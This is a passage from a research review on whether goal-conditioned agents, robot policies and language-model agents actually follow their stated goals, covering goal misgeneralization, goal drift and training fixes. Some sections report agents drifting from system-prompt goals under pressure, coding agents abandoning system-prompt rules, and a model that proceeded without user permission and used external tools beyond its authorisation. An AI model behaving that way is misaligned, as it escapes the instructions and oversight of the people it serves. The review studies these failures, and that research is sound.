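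Later work changes how the network represents the goal. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) builds the representation from estimates of how long it takes to get from one state to another, and reports better performance than earlier representations on 20 movement and manipulation tasks. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) learns from demonstrations how actions relate to observations and goals, and extends those relations to new goals. It substantially raised success on unseen goals in five simulated and two real tasks, but it needs a compact goal, such as a few coordinates. Goals given as images or sentences are left to future work, and a sentence has no obvious equivalent of g − s.

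Results on held-out tasks are harder to interpret for VLAs. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) gave VLAs further reinforcement learning on 45 MetaWorld tasks and tested them on five others. π0's success rate rose from 49.9% to 69.9%, and π0.5's from 41.2% to 59.3%. These are large gains in skill, but they don't necessarily show that the models follow their prompts more closely, since SmolVLA did almost as well without a prompt as with one on MetaWorld's easy tasks.

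### Familiar places in new combinations

An agent may also have been trained on a goal, but never from the starting state it is given. For example, some recordings may go from state 2 to 3 and others from 3 to 4, but none from 2 to 4. Recording more episodes from the same sources would never produce the missing pair. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) shows that in such cases, agents given a target state have the same trouble joining parts of different recordings as return-conditioned agents.

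Ghugare and colleagues tested this in mazes where each source of recordings covered only its own region and the agent had to travel between regions. The Decision Transformer and RvS, a simpler network that imitates actions for a given goal, both struggled. Ten times as much data barely helped the Decision Transformer, and extra layers didn't help at all. Earlier papers had reported good results on similar mazes, but Ghugare's team found that the standard recordings already contained most of the start-goal pairs used for testing.

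The remedy creates the missing pairs by taking a recorded action that led towards goal g, finding another recording that passes near g, and relabelling the action with a goal from later in that second recording. This raised RvS's success on five of six tasks. It also helped RvS collect two keys, for a return of 2, when each source of recordings had collected only one.

The relabelling needs a measure of which states are close. Two points on either side of a thin wall have similar coordinates, but an agent can't step from one to the other. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) raises the problem of unreachable goals, and instead trains the policy to maximise the estimated probability of reaching its goal. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) use a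 learned model to generate future states the agent could reach by combining what it has seen, and train on those states as goals. They report significantly better generalisation on tasks that require such combinations.

A common view is that agents need temporal-difference learning to combine experience. It estimates a state's value partly from the estimated value of the next state, so information can pass between episodes that share a state. Monte Carlo learning uses only what happened later in the same episode. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) compares the two on a grid where an agent carries boxes to target squares.

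In one set-up, the agent learned to move boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid and was then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a temporal-difference method succeeded almost every time, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. With four boxes, the temporal-difference method's success rate fell to 0%. The agent often carried a box towards the far quarter too early, which produced an arrangement of boxes it had never seen. Because it was taking boxes to the right place but couldn't handle the new arrangements, this looks more like a lack of skill than a failure to use the goal.

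In the other set-up, one of three boxes was always on its target during training, and the agent had to move all three in the test. Every arrangement of boxes was familiar, and most methods of both kinds did nearly as well as in training. Larger value networks narrowed the remaining gap, whereas Ghugare and colleagues found no benefit from a larger model. However, Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested larger networks only in this easier set-up, and their agents could practise, so it is unclear whether size would help with diagonal moves or with Ghugare and colleagues' mazes.

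### When the reward fits two goals

Related work studies agents with no separate goal input. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on video games using only the pixels on the screen and a reward. In one game, CoinRun, the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles competently on the way.

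This agent had no goal input telling it to fetch the coin, so it wasn't disobeying one. The cause is similar to that of a scene shortcut, because the coin was always at the end of the level in training, and reaching either one earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. If the agent had died or got stuck, that would have been a failure of capability.

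*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that failed in two different ways. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view vertically, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order, it skilfully followed that partner, even though it could see its own negative rewards, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent had no instruction, but the partner's route worked much like one.

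Varying the goal's location during training can help. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. But a small amount of variety isn't always enough. In a maze game where a mouse searches for cheese, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top-right corner, and the mouse learned to go to that corner. When they trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a larger area around the corner, the agents still relied on location until that area was quite large.

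It can also be difficult to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Yet the part of its network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so that part had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

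### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

One of these maze networks was trained in mazes where the cheese was somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner.

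The mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner depended partly on the layout. Mini and colleagues predicted it from three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances eliminated a little over a third of the errors. The straight-line distance from the fork still mattered after accounting for the number of steps, so the length of the walk alone doesn't explain the mouse's choice.

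In one layer of a network that moves a mouse through mazes, researchers found 11 channels (grids of activity that roughly map the maze) that tracked the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Researchers could also steer the mouse by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values at a chosen location, and the mouse often went there instead of to the cheese.

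The network therefore contains something that works a bit like a goal input, although its designers never gave it one. Editing it gave only partial control over the mouse, which sometimes ignored the edited location, much as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Moving the cheese itself had a stronger effect.

### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents and found a more specific cause than a general preference for colour over shape.

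They first corrected a flaw in the comparison. Shrinking the screen image for the network had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. With both objects clearly visible in a simpler maze, most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

A screen makes yellow by combining red and green light, and the network receives red, green and blue as separate images, so it can find a yellow line using either the red or the green image. An agent that relies on green will detect the yellow gem but have trouble detecting a red line, so it will appear to prefer colour to shape. On black backgrounds, agents that chose a green line over a red one also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line. This tendency explained 56% of the variation between agents, so the choice of colour channel seems to be a major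 cause but not the only one.

These agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Retraining with another seed could reverse the preference. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing one agent, or even a hundred, can easily miss such a case.

### Stated goals and implicit ones

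*Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) connects agents that misgeneralize goals with goal-conditioned ones. In its simple environment, a user could set some goals through an explicit input but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice of goal was often hard to explain. The paper tentatively suggests that subtle features of the environment act as an implicit goal input and help determine which goal an agent pursues.

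An explicit goal input may have to compete with implicit goals suggested by the surroundings. The maze network fits this idea, since the distance to the cheese helped predict whether the mouse went for it. So does a vision-language-action model (VLA) that relies on a scene shortcut, where the look of the table determines the task. If goals do compete in this way, a test that changes only the instruction could show a robot obeying in one room but not in another.

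### Predicting which goal wins

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their agents also had no goal input. Each learned to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach another. Brown and Young trained 108 agents this way, plus 190 in mazes that also contained a distracting object. They tested all 298 on each of the 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

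The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using three quarters of an agent's match-ups, and the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining match-ups, excluding near-ties. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

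Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross continued to favour blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal's other feature. An agent trained on a red diamond could already find a red cross by its colour. Training it next on the red cross made it favour red more, but it favoured crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

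Their model gives each object a value

v = φ · S w

where φ marks the object's colour and shape, w is a list of ten numbers that change during training, and S is a fixed matrix. S sets how strongly each feature affects learning and how much training on one feature spills over to others. In a maze with objects a and b, the predicted probability of reaching a first is

exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1)

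where the 1 stands for reaching neither. To predict an agent's preferences, the model simulates its training by adjusting w at each stage to make that stage's goal more likely. All the agents share the same S and two other fitted numbers.

Suppose w starts at zero and the agent trains on a red cross. With the fitted S, a blue cross then has 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond has 29%, so the model predicts that the agent will usually choose the blue cross over the red diamond.

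The next table compares the model with simpler versions of it. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, and 0 is perfect. The percentages come from the data used to fit the models, and leave out near-ties.

| Model | Loss on held-out training histories | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 87.1% |
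| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 77.3% |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | – |

An agent's earlier training clearly helps predict its preferences, but the order of the training stages adds little on average. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two fairly well. Its loss was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for predicting equal chances.

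The 87.7% figure somewhat overstates accuracy. When Brown and Young considered only episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects, accuracy was 79.0%, probably because more of the difficult match-ups then counted. They also trained each agent with only one random seed. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed can reverse a preference, some of the remaining errors may come from chance differences that no model based on training history could predict.

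## Language-model agents whose goal is in the prompt

A language-model agent receives its goal as text, for example "maximise this fund's profits". The model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on all the text so far. When it writes an action, such as buying a stock, a program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

A robot policy π(a | s, g) usually has a separate input for the goal, which the user fills with an instruction. A language model receives the goal and everything else as one sequence of text. This usually starts with the developer's instructions, in a system prompt, followed by the user's messages, documents, the results of actions and the model's own earlier replies. Markers separate these parts, but the model has to learn in training which of them can set the goal. An email or a comment in a file can also contain an instruction.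 The original goal also becomes a smaller share of the text as the history grows.

Training probably gives language models a stronger incentive to use their goal input than it gives most robots. The same document might come with a request to translate it, shorten it or reply to it, so the goal is hard to predict from the document alone (H(g | s) is high), and a model that ignored the request would usually be wrong. But training also gives models habits, such as protecting people's privacy, that can conflict with the prompt.

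### When examples make the prompt redundant

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) trained language models on a few labelled examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models often learned about as fast with irrelevant or misleading prompts as with prompts that described the task properly. The labelled examples already identified the task, so a good prompt added little information.

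Developers have since trained models much more heavily to follow instructions, and the prompt is often an agent's only indication of its goal, at least at the start. During a long run, however, the agent's earlier actions also serve as examples, and they may fit a different goal from the one in the prompt.

### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, in mazes written out as text. They showed the model the whole maze and prompted it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time.

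The agent used the goal's position and didn't just favour certain directions. When the researchers swapped the start and the goal, or rotated or reflected the maze, its performance didn't change significantly. They then added a key to some mazes.

| Maze | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door on the route | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short routes, key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
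| The same two routes, no key | 75.5% | – |

The key was useless because there was no door, but the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. The stated goal still controlled most of what the agent did, since 97.2% of its moves were optimal on average. The detours were mostly short. Even if all the wasted moves came from the runs where it took the key, they would make up only about one in six moves in those runs.

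The 67% figure is weaker evidence of disobedience because the route with the key was as short as the one without it. It also lacks a baseline, because Arghal and colleagues don't report how often the agent took that route when there was no key on it. The drop in success from 75.5% to 71.4% is too small to mean much with about 100 runs of each kind.

They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in games, and that this habit competed with the prompt. But the prompt may have been partly responsible. Even when the maze had no door, it explained how keys open doors and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before opening one. The agent may have followed this advice where it didn't apply. Removing the advice, or replacing the key with an unfamiliar symbol, would help separate the two explanations.

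### Did the agent misread the maze?

An agent that goes the wrong way may be trying to reach the goal but be mistaken about where it is. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate ability from willingness by measuring what a model can do on subtasks, then checking whether it uses those abilities in a larger task. Arghal and colleagues instead looked for a representation of the maze in the agent's internal activity.

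The researchers trained a small network to predict what was in each cell from this activity. It was right for around 70% of cells, and it placed the goal less than two steps from its true position on average, even in the largest mazes. They then worked out which moves would be best on the map decoded by this network. Of the agent's moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many of the agent's errors came from misreading the maze.

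This is fairly weak evidence, because the decoded map is often wrong when the agent is right. About 87% of the agent's moves were optimal in the real maze, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. Most of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right in the real maze (87% in the smallest mazes and 61% in the largest). And with only four possible moves, a wrong move will sometimes be right on a slightly different map by chance.

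Replacing the model's internal activity at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while replacing it at every layer always did. So although the decoder can extract information about the maze from one layer, that layer alone doesn't seem to control the agent.

The decoded maps can't explain the detours to the key, because the maps came from mazes without keys and the decoder had no category for a key.

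### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over a long run. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and each goal had its own group of suitable stocks. Every simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and could buy and sell. It also received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no direct instruction to switch.

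Let φ be the share of the available money that an agent invests in stocks suited to its stated goal. The drift score compares a run under pressure with a baseline run without it:

drift = φ_baseline − φ_pressure

If an agent invests 80% of its money in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. A negative result counts as 0. A second score measures inaction, meaning the agent's failure to sell unsuitable stocks it already holds.

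When the prompt only stated the goal, drift after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal", and that it should completely ignore the other goal, nearly eliminated the drift. Much of the original drift may therefore have come from a vague prompt, since a fund manager told to maximise profits might reasonably still listen to complaints from the fund's stakeholders.

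In a harder test, the prompt told agents to pursue profits first, as a step towards reducing emissions, and to switch to that goal once they had met a condition such as reaching a certain fund size. These prompts always used the more explicit wording. The table compares the two tests.

| Model | Drift under pressure (profit goal, plain prompt) | Behaviour when it had to switch goals |
|---|---|---|
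| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | No drift in its purchases in 240 runs |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Drifted more after longer first phases |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5–0.6 | Bought suitable stocks, but increasingly failed to sell the old ones |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5–0.6 | Drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit |

The Haiku result is for switching without added pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost perfect in the harder test, although it was among the worst under pressure with a plain prompt. A drift score therefore describes a model with a particular prompt, and is weak evidence about the model alone.

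### Copying the history

The system prompt was tens of thousands of tokens back by the time the agents drifted, but that distance alone doesn't explain the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that just repeated one token, most drift scores fell sharply.

Arike and colleagues then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless sentences. Drift increased with the number of these replies and tended to be worst in the models that had drifted most before. They conclude that agents drift mainly because they copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Some imitation-trained agents similarly learn to repeat their previous action.

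The evidence for this is only suggestive, as the paper acknowledges, because most correlations between the two tests were not statistically significant. The test also can't distinguish an agent that adopts another goal from one that stops functioning. An agent that copied the nonsense would make no trades and get the maximum drift score without pursuing profits.

### Newer models and inherited drift

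In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with models from 2025: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested the last two with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out its thoughts before acting. When explicitly prompted to maximise profits, none of the models drifted under pressure over 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations.

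The models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually seemed to identify the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently followed the system prompt. All of these takeovers continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different run might have given different results. But the risk is practical, since agents often continue work that another agent started.

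Menon and colleagues also ran something close to a swapping test. After an agent had pursued profits for 15 quarters, they rewrote the system prompt to make lower emissions the goal and left the rest of the history in place. In a separate test, they put the profit goal in the system prompt and the emissions goal in a user message immediately after it.

| Model | Adopted the new goal when the system prompt changed | Followed the system prompt over the user |
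|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Reliably | In every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both versions | Reliably | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Usually | More often than the standard version |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Consistently failed | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | Consistently failed | More than any model except the two GPT-5 models |

The stated goal clearly controls what some of these agents do, even when 15 quarters of history run contrary to it. The second test is harder to interpret because an agent that follows the user is still following a stated goal, so whether it is obedient depends on whose instructions should take priority.

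A preference for one of the goals could also explain the results of both tests, since Gemini pursued lower emissions in both and Qwen mostly pursued profits in both. A fixed preference can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini kept pursuing profits under pressure and Qwen drifted away from profits when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Repeating both tests with the goals swapped would show how much preference matters.

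Some apparent drift also came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly after a takeover only when the prompt was explicit that the budget included stocks the model already held.

The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to prioritize by medical need. Most models followed the stated goal, though one might hope they would object. They also recovered from another agent's drift more easily than in the trading simulation. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

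### Rules that conflict with training

Values from training had a stronger effect on coding agents. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of 12 programming requests and a rule in the system prompt. For instance, one rule was to skip a security check to make the program faster, and the opposite rule was to always run the check. In some runs, the code included comments with arguments against the rule.

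GPT-5 mini broke the rule favouring speed more and more often when comments argued for security, and by the ninth request it did so in every run. It hardly ever broke the opposite rule, which favoured security. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke rules without pressure, but it did abandon a rule against anonymising user data when comments appealed to privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 did the opposite, sometimes dropping a privacy rule when comments argued that the full data were more useful.

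While designing their emails, Arike and colleagues had similarly noticed that appeals to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value, influenced agents more than blunt demands did.

However, some of the comments did more than appeal to values. The most severe comment in the privacy test was a notice that legal compliance now prohibited what the system prompt required, "effective immediately". A human programmer who found such a notice might well stop following the original rule, or at least ask someone. The agent has to decide from the text alone whether the notice really changes its instructions, a problem that a robot with a separate instruction input doesn't have.

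### Staying on task in long runs

Current agents can work for hours without losing track of the task, at least when nothing diverts them. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built browser games from written specifications, using around a thousand model calls per game. A language model then reviewed a sample of each agent's operations and judged that 100% of GPT-6 Astra's still served the task, compared with 99.7% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 96.1% of Kimi K3's. On the largest games, the figures for the last quarter of the run were 100%, 100% and 96.2%.

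This test runs much longer than the trading simulation, but obeying the goal is easier in it. No one argued for a different game. Late in a run, the agent's folder is also full of code for the game it is meant to build, so it could infer the goal from that code, much as a robot can infer its usual task from a familiar table. Changing the specification halfway through would better test whether the written goal still controls the work.

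Drift can also be hard to distinguish from adaptation. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall goal, as when an agent that checks other agents' work rejects answers that are already good enough. But agents also need to revise their subgoals. In the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its own initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% by the last quarter, though all the work the reviewer sampled still served the task. Bai and colleagues reasonably call this adaptation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that there is still no standard criterion for separating drift from adaptation.

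An agent can also pursue the right goal but ignore the limits on how to pursue it. Most of Kimi K3's lapses were of this kind, such as starting to code when asked only to plan. Excluding these lapses raises its score from 96.1% to 99.3%.

OpenAI found a more serious version of this problem in its own tests, and in September 2026 it cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation", among other things. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used external tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

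Jain doesn't say how often this happened, so it is hard to compare with the other results. The model was also better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, so it was probably still working towards what users wanted done. A score like Bai and colleagues' could easily miss the problem, because a step the user never authorised can still help complete the task.

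## Ways to make the goal input count

Firmer wording kept trading agents on task, but it can't do much for a robot arm that lifts the bowl regardless of the instruction. Developers instead have to change the robot's training data, change its training objective, or correct its movements as it produces them. Most of this work is on vision-language-action models, although the return-conditioned network was redesigned for the same purpose.

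### Data that make both inputs necessary

Showing a robot one scene with several instructions makes the instruction necessary, and showing it one instruction in several layouts makes the layout necessary.

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds instructions to existing recordings of ground robots driving around, which had none. A program cut each recording into simple pieces such as "turn left" or "go forward", based on how the robot's heading changed. At each cut, an image-and-text model generated an instruction for something else the robot could have done, such as heading for a door on the left, along with the simple command that would start it. A small policy trained on the simple commands then supplied the movement. This policy has little chance to ignore its input, because the program derived each training command from the recorded movement.

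Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound on the conditional mutual information between action and goal, which is the price of ignoring the goal. If c is the simple command that describes a movement, then

I(a; g | s) ≥ H(c | s) − H(c | g, s)

Suppose the robot always went forward at a certain spot in the original data. The action c is then certain, so the bound is 0 bits and a policy that ignores the instruction might have no loss there. If new data make going forward, turning left, turning right and stopping equally common at that spot, each with its own instruction, H(c | s) is 2 bits and H(c | g, s) is 0. A policy that ignores the instruction then has a loss of at least 2 bits there.

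In navigation tests with 27 prompts in three environments, a model trained with these additions outperformed one trained without them by 27%, which must mean percentage points, since the success rate also doubled. A robot arm working among distracting objects improved by a similar amount. However, the generated movements are short, and the data contain no images of what the robot would have seen after making them.

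Chen and colleagues, who proposed the lookup model of π0.5, keep the instruction and change the scene. Their Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT) uses pairs of demonstrations, (s, g, a) and (s′, g, a′), in which the same instruction g needs a different movement in each scene. To make a pair in LIBERO, they mirror or shift the objects in a recorded scene, transform the gripper's path to match, run it in the simulator and keep it if it succeeds. Training then adds up the ordinary imitation loss on both demonstrations before updating the network:

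loss = L(s, g, a) + L(s′, g, a′)

The table compares π0.5 trained this way with π0.5 trained normally for the same number of steps. In both cases, the language part of the network stayed fixed.

| Suite | Objects swapped: normal | Objects swapped: ECT | Task changed: normal | Task changed: ECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52.7% | 74.4% | 22.3% | 22.1% |
| Object | 38.3% | 70.8% | 23.0% | 31.3% |
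| Goal | 41.3% | 55.5% | 20.6% | 35.7% |
| Long | 12.7% | 34.7% | 19.5% | 22.5% |
| Average | 36% | 59% | 21% | 28% |

Most of the improvement came from the new demonstrations. A robot trained on them without pairing averaged 56% with swapped objects, so pairing added only about 3 points. Pairing helped more on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark whose original demonstrations already show the same instruction in different scenes. There, pairing alone raised the share of test runs in which π0.5 completed five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%, though each figure comes from a single training run.

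Chen and colleagues also tested the idea on a physical robot arm, with the number of demonstrations fixed at 400. When all 400 used one layout, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. Spreading the demonstrations over four layouts raised this to 30, and pairing them raised it to 35. In familiar positions, successes fell from 40 of 40 to 37.

In an early version of the method, Chen and colleagues mirrored each scene in the Object suite from front to back. This changed the movement the robot needed but left the most prominent objects in much the same parts of the image, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The robot was getting the same instruction and nearly the same picture for two different movements, so it had no easy way to choose between them. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects as well, solved this by making the two scenes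 look different.

A robot trained with ECT learns only the distinctions that its training data contain. When the instruction gave a new destination in a Spatial scene, the ECT-trained robot completed the old placement in 3 of 30 episodes, while the official π0.5 did so in 29. When the instruction named a new object, the ECT-trained robot still picked up the bowl, because every Spatial instruction in training is about a bowl. This is probably why changed tasks on Spatial show no gain. Across the 381 altered episodes that Chen and colleagues had used to diagnose π0.5, the ECT-trained robot met or nearly met the new requirement in 48%, up from 27%, but it still followed a familiar behaviour in 47%.

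### Objectives that reward using the instruction

New demonstrations are expensive, and LangForce is an attempt to get more from existing ones. Lian and colleagues want to reward the policy for actions that the instruction makes more likely:

log π(a | s, g) − log p(a | s)

Here p(a | s) is the probability that a vision-only policy gives the action. If an action has probability 0.9 with the instruction and 0.3 without it, the difference in log probability is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the probability is 0.9 either way, the difference is 0, so the policy gets no credit for an action that is just as likely from the scene alone.

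LangForce estimates both terms by running one network on two orderings of the same input. Each position in the network can draw only on earlier positions. Lian and colleagues add 64 positions that collect information for the part that generates movements. In the vision-only branch, these positions come after the image but before the instruction, so they can hold only visual information. In the full branch, they come after both. Both branches learn to predict the demonstrator's movements, but the robot runs only the full branch, so the vision-only branch doesn't slow it down.

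The reward that Lian and colleagues actually compute is less direct than the formula. By Bayes' rule, the difference above equals

log p(g | a, s) − log p(g | s)

which is how much the action helps to predict the instruction. They approximate it by comparing how well the network predicts the instruction's words from the image plus the 64 positions with how well it predicts them from the image alone. But they take the 64 positions from the vision-only branch, where these can't contain anything about the instruction that isn't already in the image. There is also little for the intended reward to find when each scene has one task, because its average over the training data is then close to zero.

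The extra term may instead help by giving the network constant practice at predicting text. In Lian and colleagues' examples, the LangForce model could still solve a maths problem after robot training, while the same model trained normally produced gibberish.

On SimplerEnv, LangForce succeeded in 66.5% of trials, compared with 55.2% for the normally trained model. Adding the 64 positions without the two-branch training gave 57.5%, so most of the gain came from that training. But each of SimplerEnv's four tasks has its own set of objects, so a higher score there doesn't necessarily mean better obedience. A test on a physical arm is more relevant, because the demonstrations for four vegetables all came from the same scene. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials there, and the normally trained model in 71. On the altered LIBERO tasks, LangForce handled changed instructions better than π0.5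 but moved objects worse.

Task scrubbing makes the visual shortcut harder to learn. Gerigk and colleagues attach a small classifier that learns to identify the task from the network's image features. The part of the network that produces those features receives the classifier's training signal with its sign reversed, so it learns to make the task harder to identify. The total loss is

L = L_action + k L_task

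where L_task is the classifier's loss and k sets how strongly it affects training. The next table shows the results when the camera angle had revealed the task in training, for both the trained and the crossed pairings of instruction and angle.

| Model | Success, crossed: before | After | Shortcut rate: before | After | Success, trained pairings: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 74% |
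| π0 | 0% | 48% | 99% | 0% | 70% | 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 28% | 66% | 45% |

SmolVLA improved a lot even though it had no shortcut to remove, so part of the benefit of scrubbing is better handling of unfamiliar camera angles. The π0.5 average combines two training runs in which scrubbing worked with a third in which the shortcut rate was still about 90%. On a physical arm, scrubbing eliminated the shortcut that a blue towel in the background had caused, both in SmolVLA and in the variant with an earlier image-and-text model.

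Scrubbing doesn't erase the cue, since a new classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image features. Gerigk and colleagues think that the features keep changing during training, which makes the instruction a steadier guide to the task. They chose k partly by checking success on the crossed pairings, which a developer who doesn't know the shortcut couldn't do. They also tested only two-task settings. With many tasks, the objects on the table also help to identify the task, and scrubbing might hide information that the robot needs.

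Two other methods begin by training a vision-only policy on purpose. Xu and colleagues' BayesVLA splits the policy into two factors:

π(a | s, g) ∝ p(a | s) × L(g | s, a)

BayesVLA splits the policy into two factors. The first, p(a | s), models which actions make sense in a scene, and the second, L(g | s, a), measures how well each action fits the instruction. BayesVLA learns p(a | s) without instructions, freezes it, and then trains additional layers that take the instruction as input. Once the vision-only part can no longer improve, using the instruction should be the easiest way to reduce the loss further.

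BayesVLA succeeded in 10% of changed tasks on the Object suite, compared with 1% for π0.5, and in 21% of episodes with moved objects, compared with 17%. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the data. They trained a classifier to predict the instruction from a single frame of that suite, and the remaining uncertainty, H(g | s), was about 10⁻⁹. Their information bound implies that using the instruction could barely reduce the loss, whichever part of the network they froze.

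Action-expert pretraining (APT) also starts without instructions, but it later trains the vision-only part together with everything else. Xu and colleagues report that APT averaged 27% success on altered LIBERO tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5 and 14% for LangForce. On a physical arm, APT picked and placed unfamiliar objects in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 11 for π0.5.

### Corrections while the robot is running

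Fang and colleagues leave the trained model as it is and exaggerate the effect of the instruction. Their counterfactual action guidance predicts each movement twice, once with the instruction (a_c) and once without it (a_u), and the robot makes the movement

a = a_u + w(a_c − a_u)

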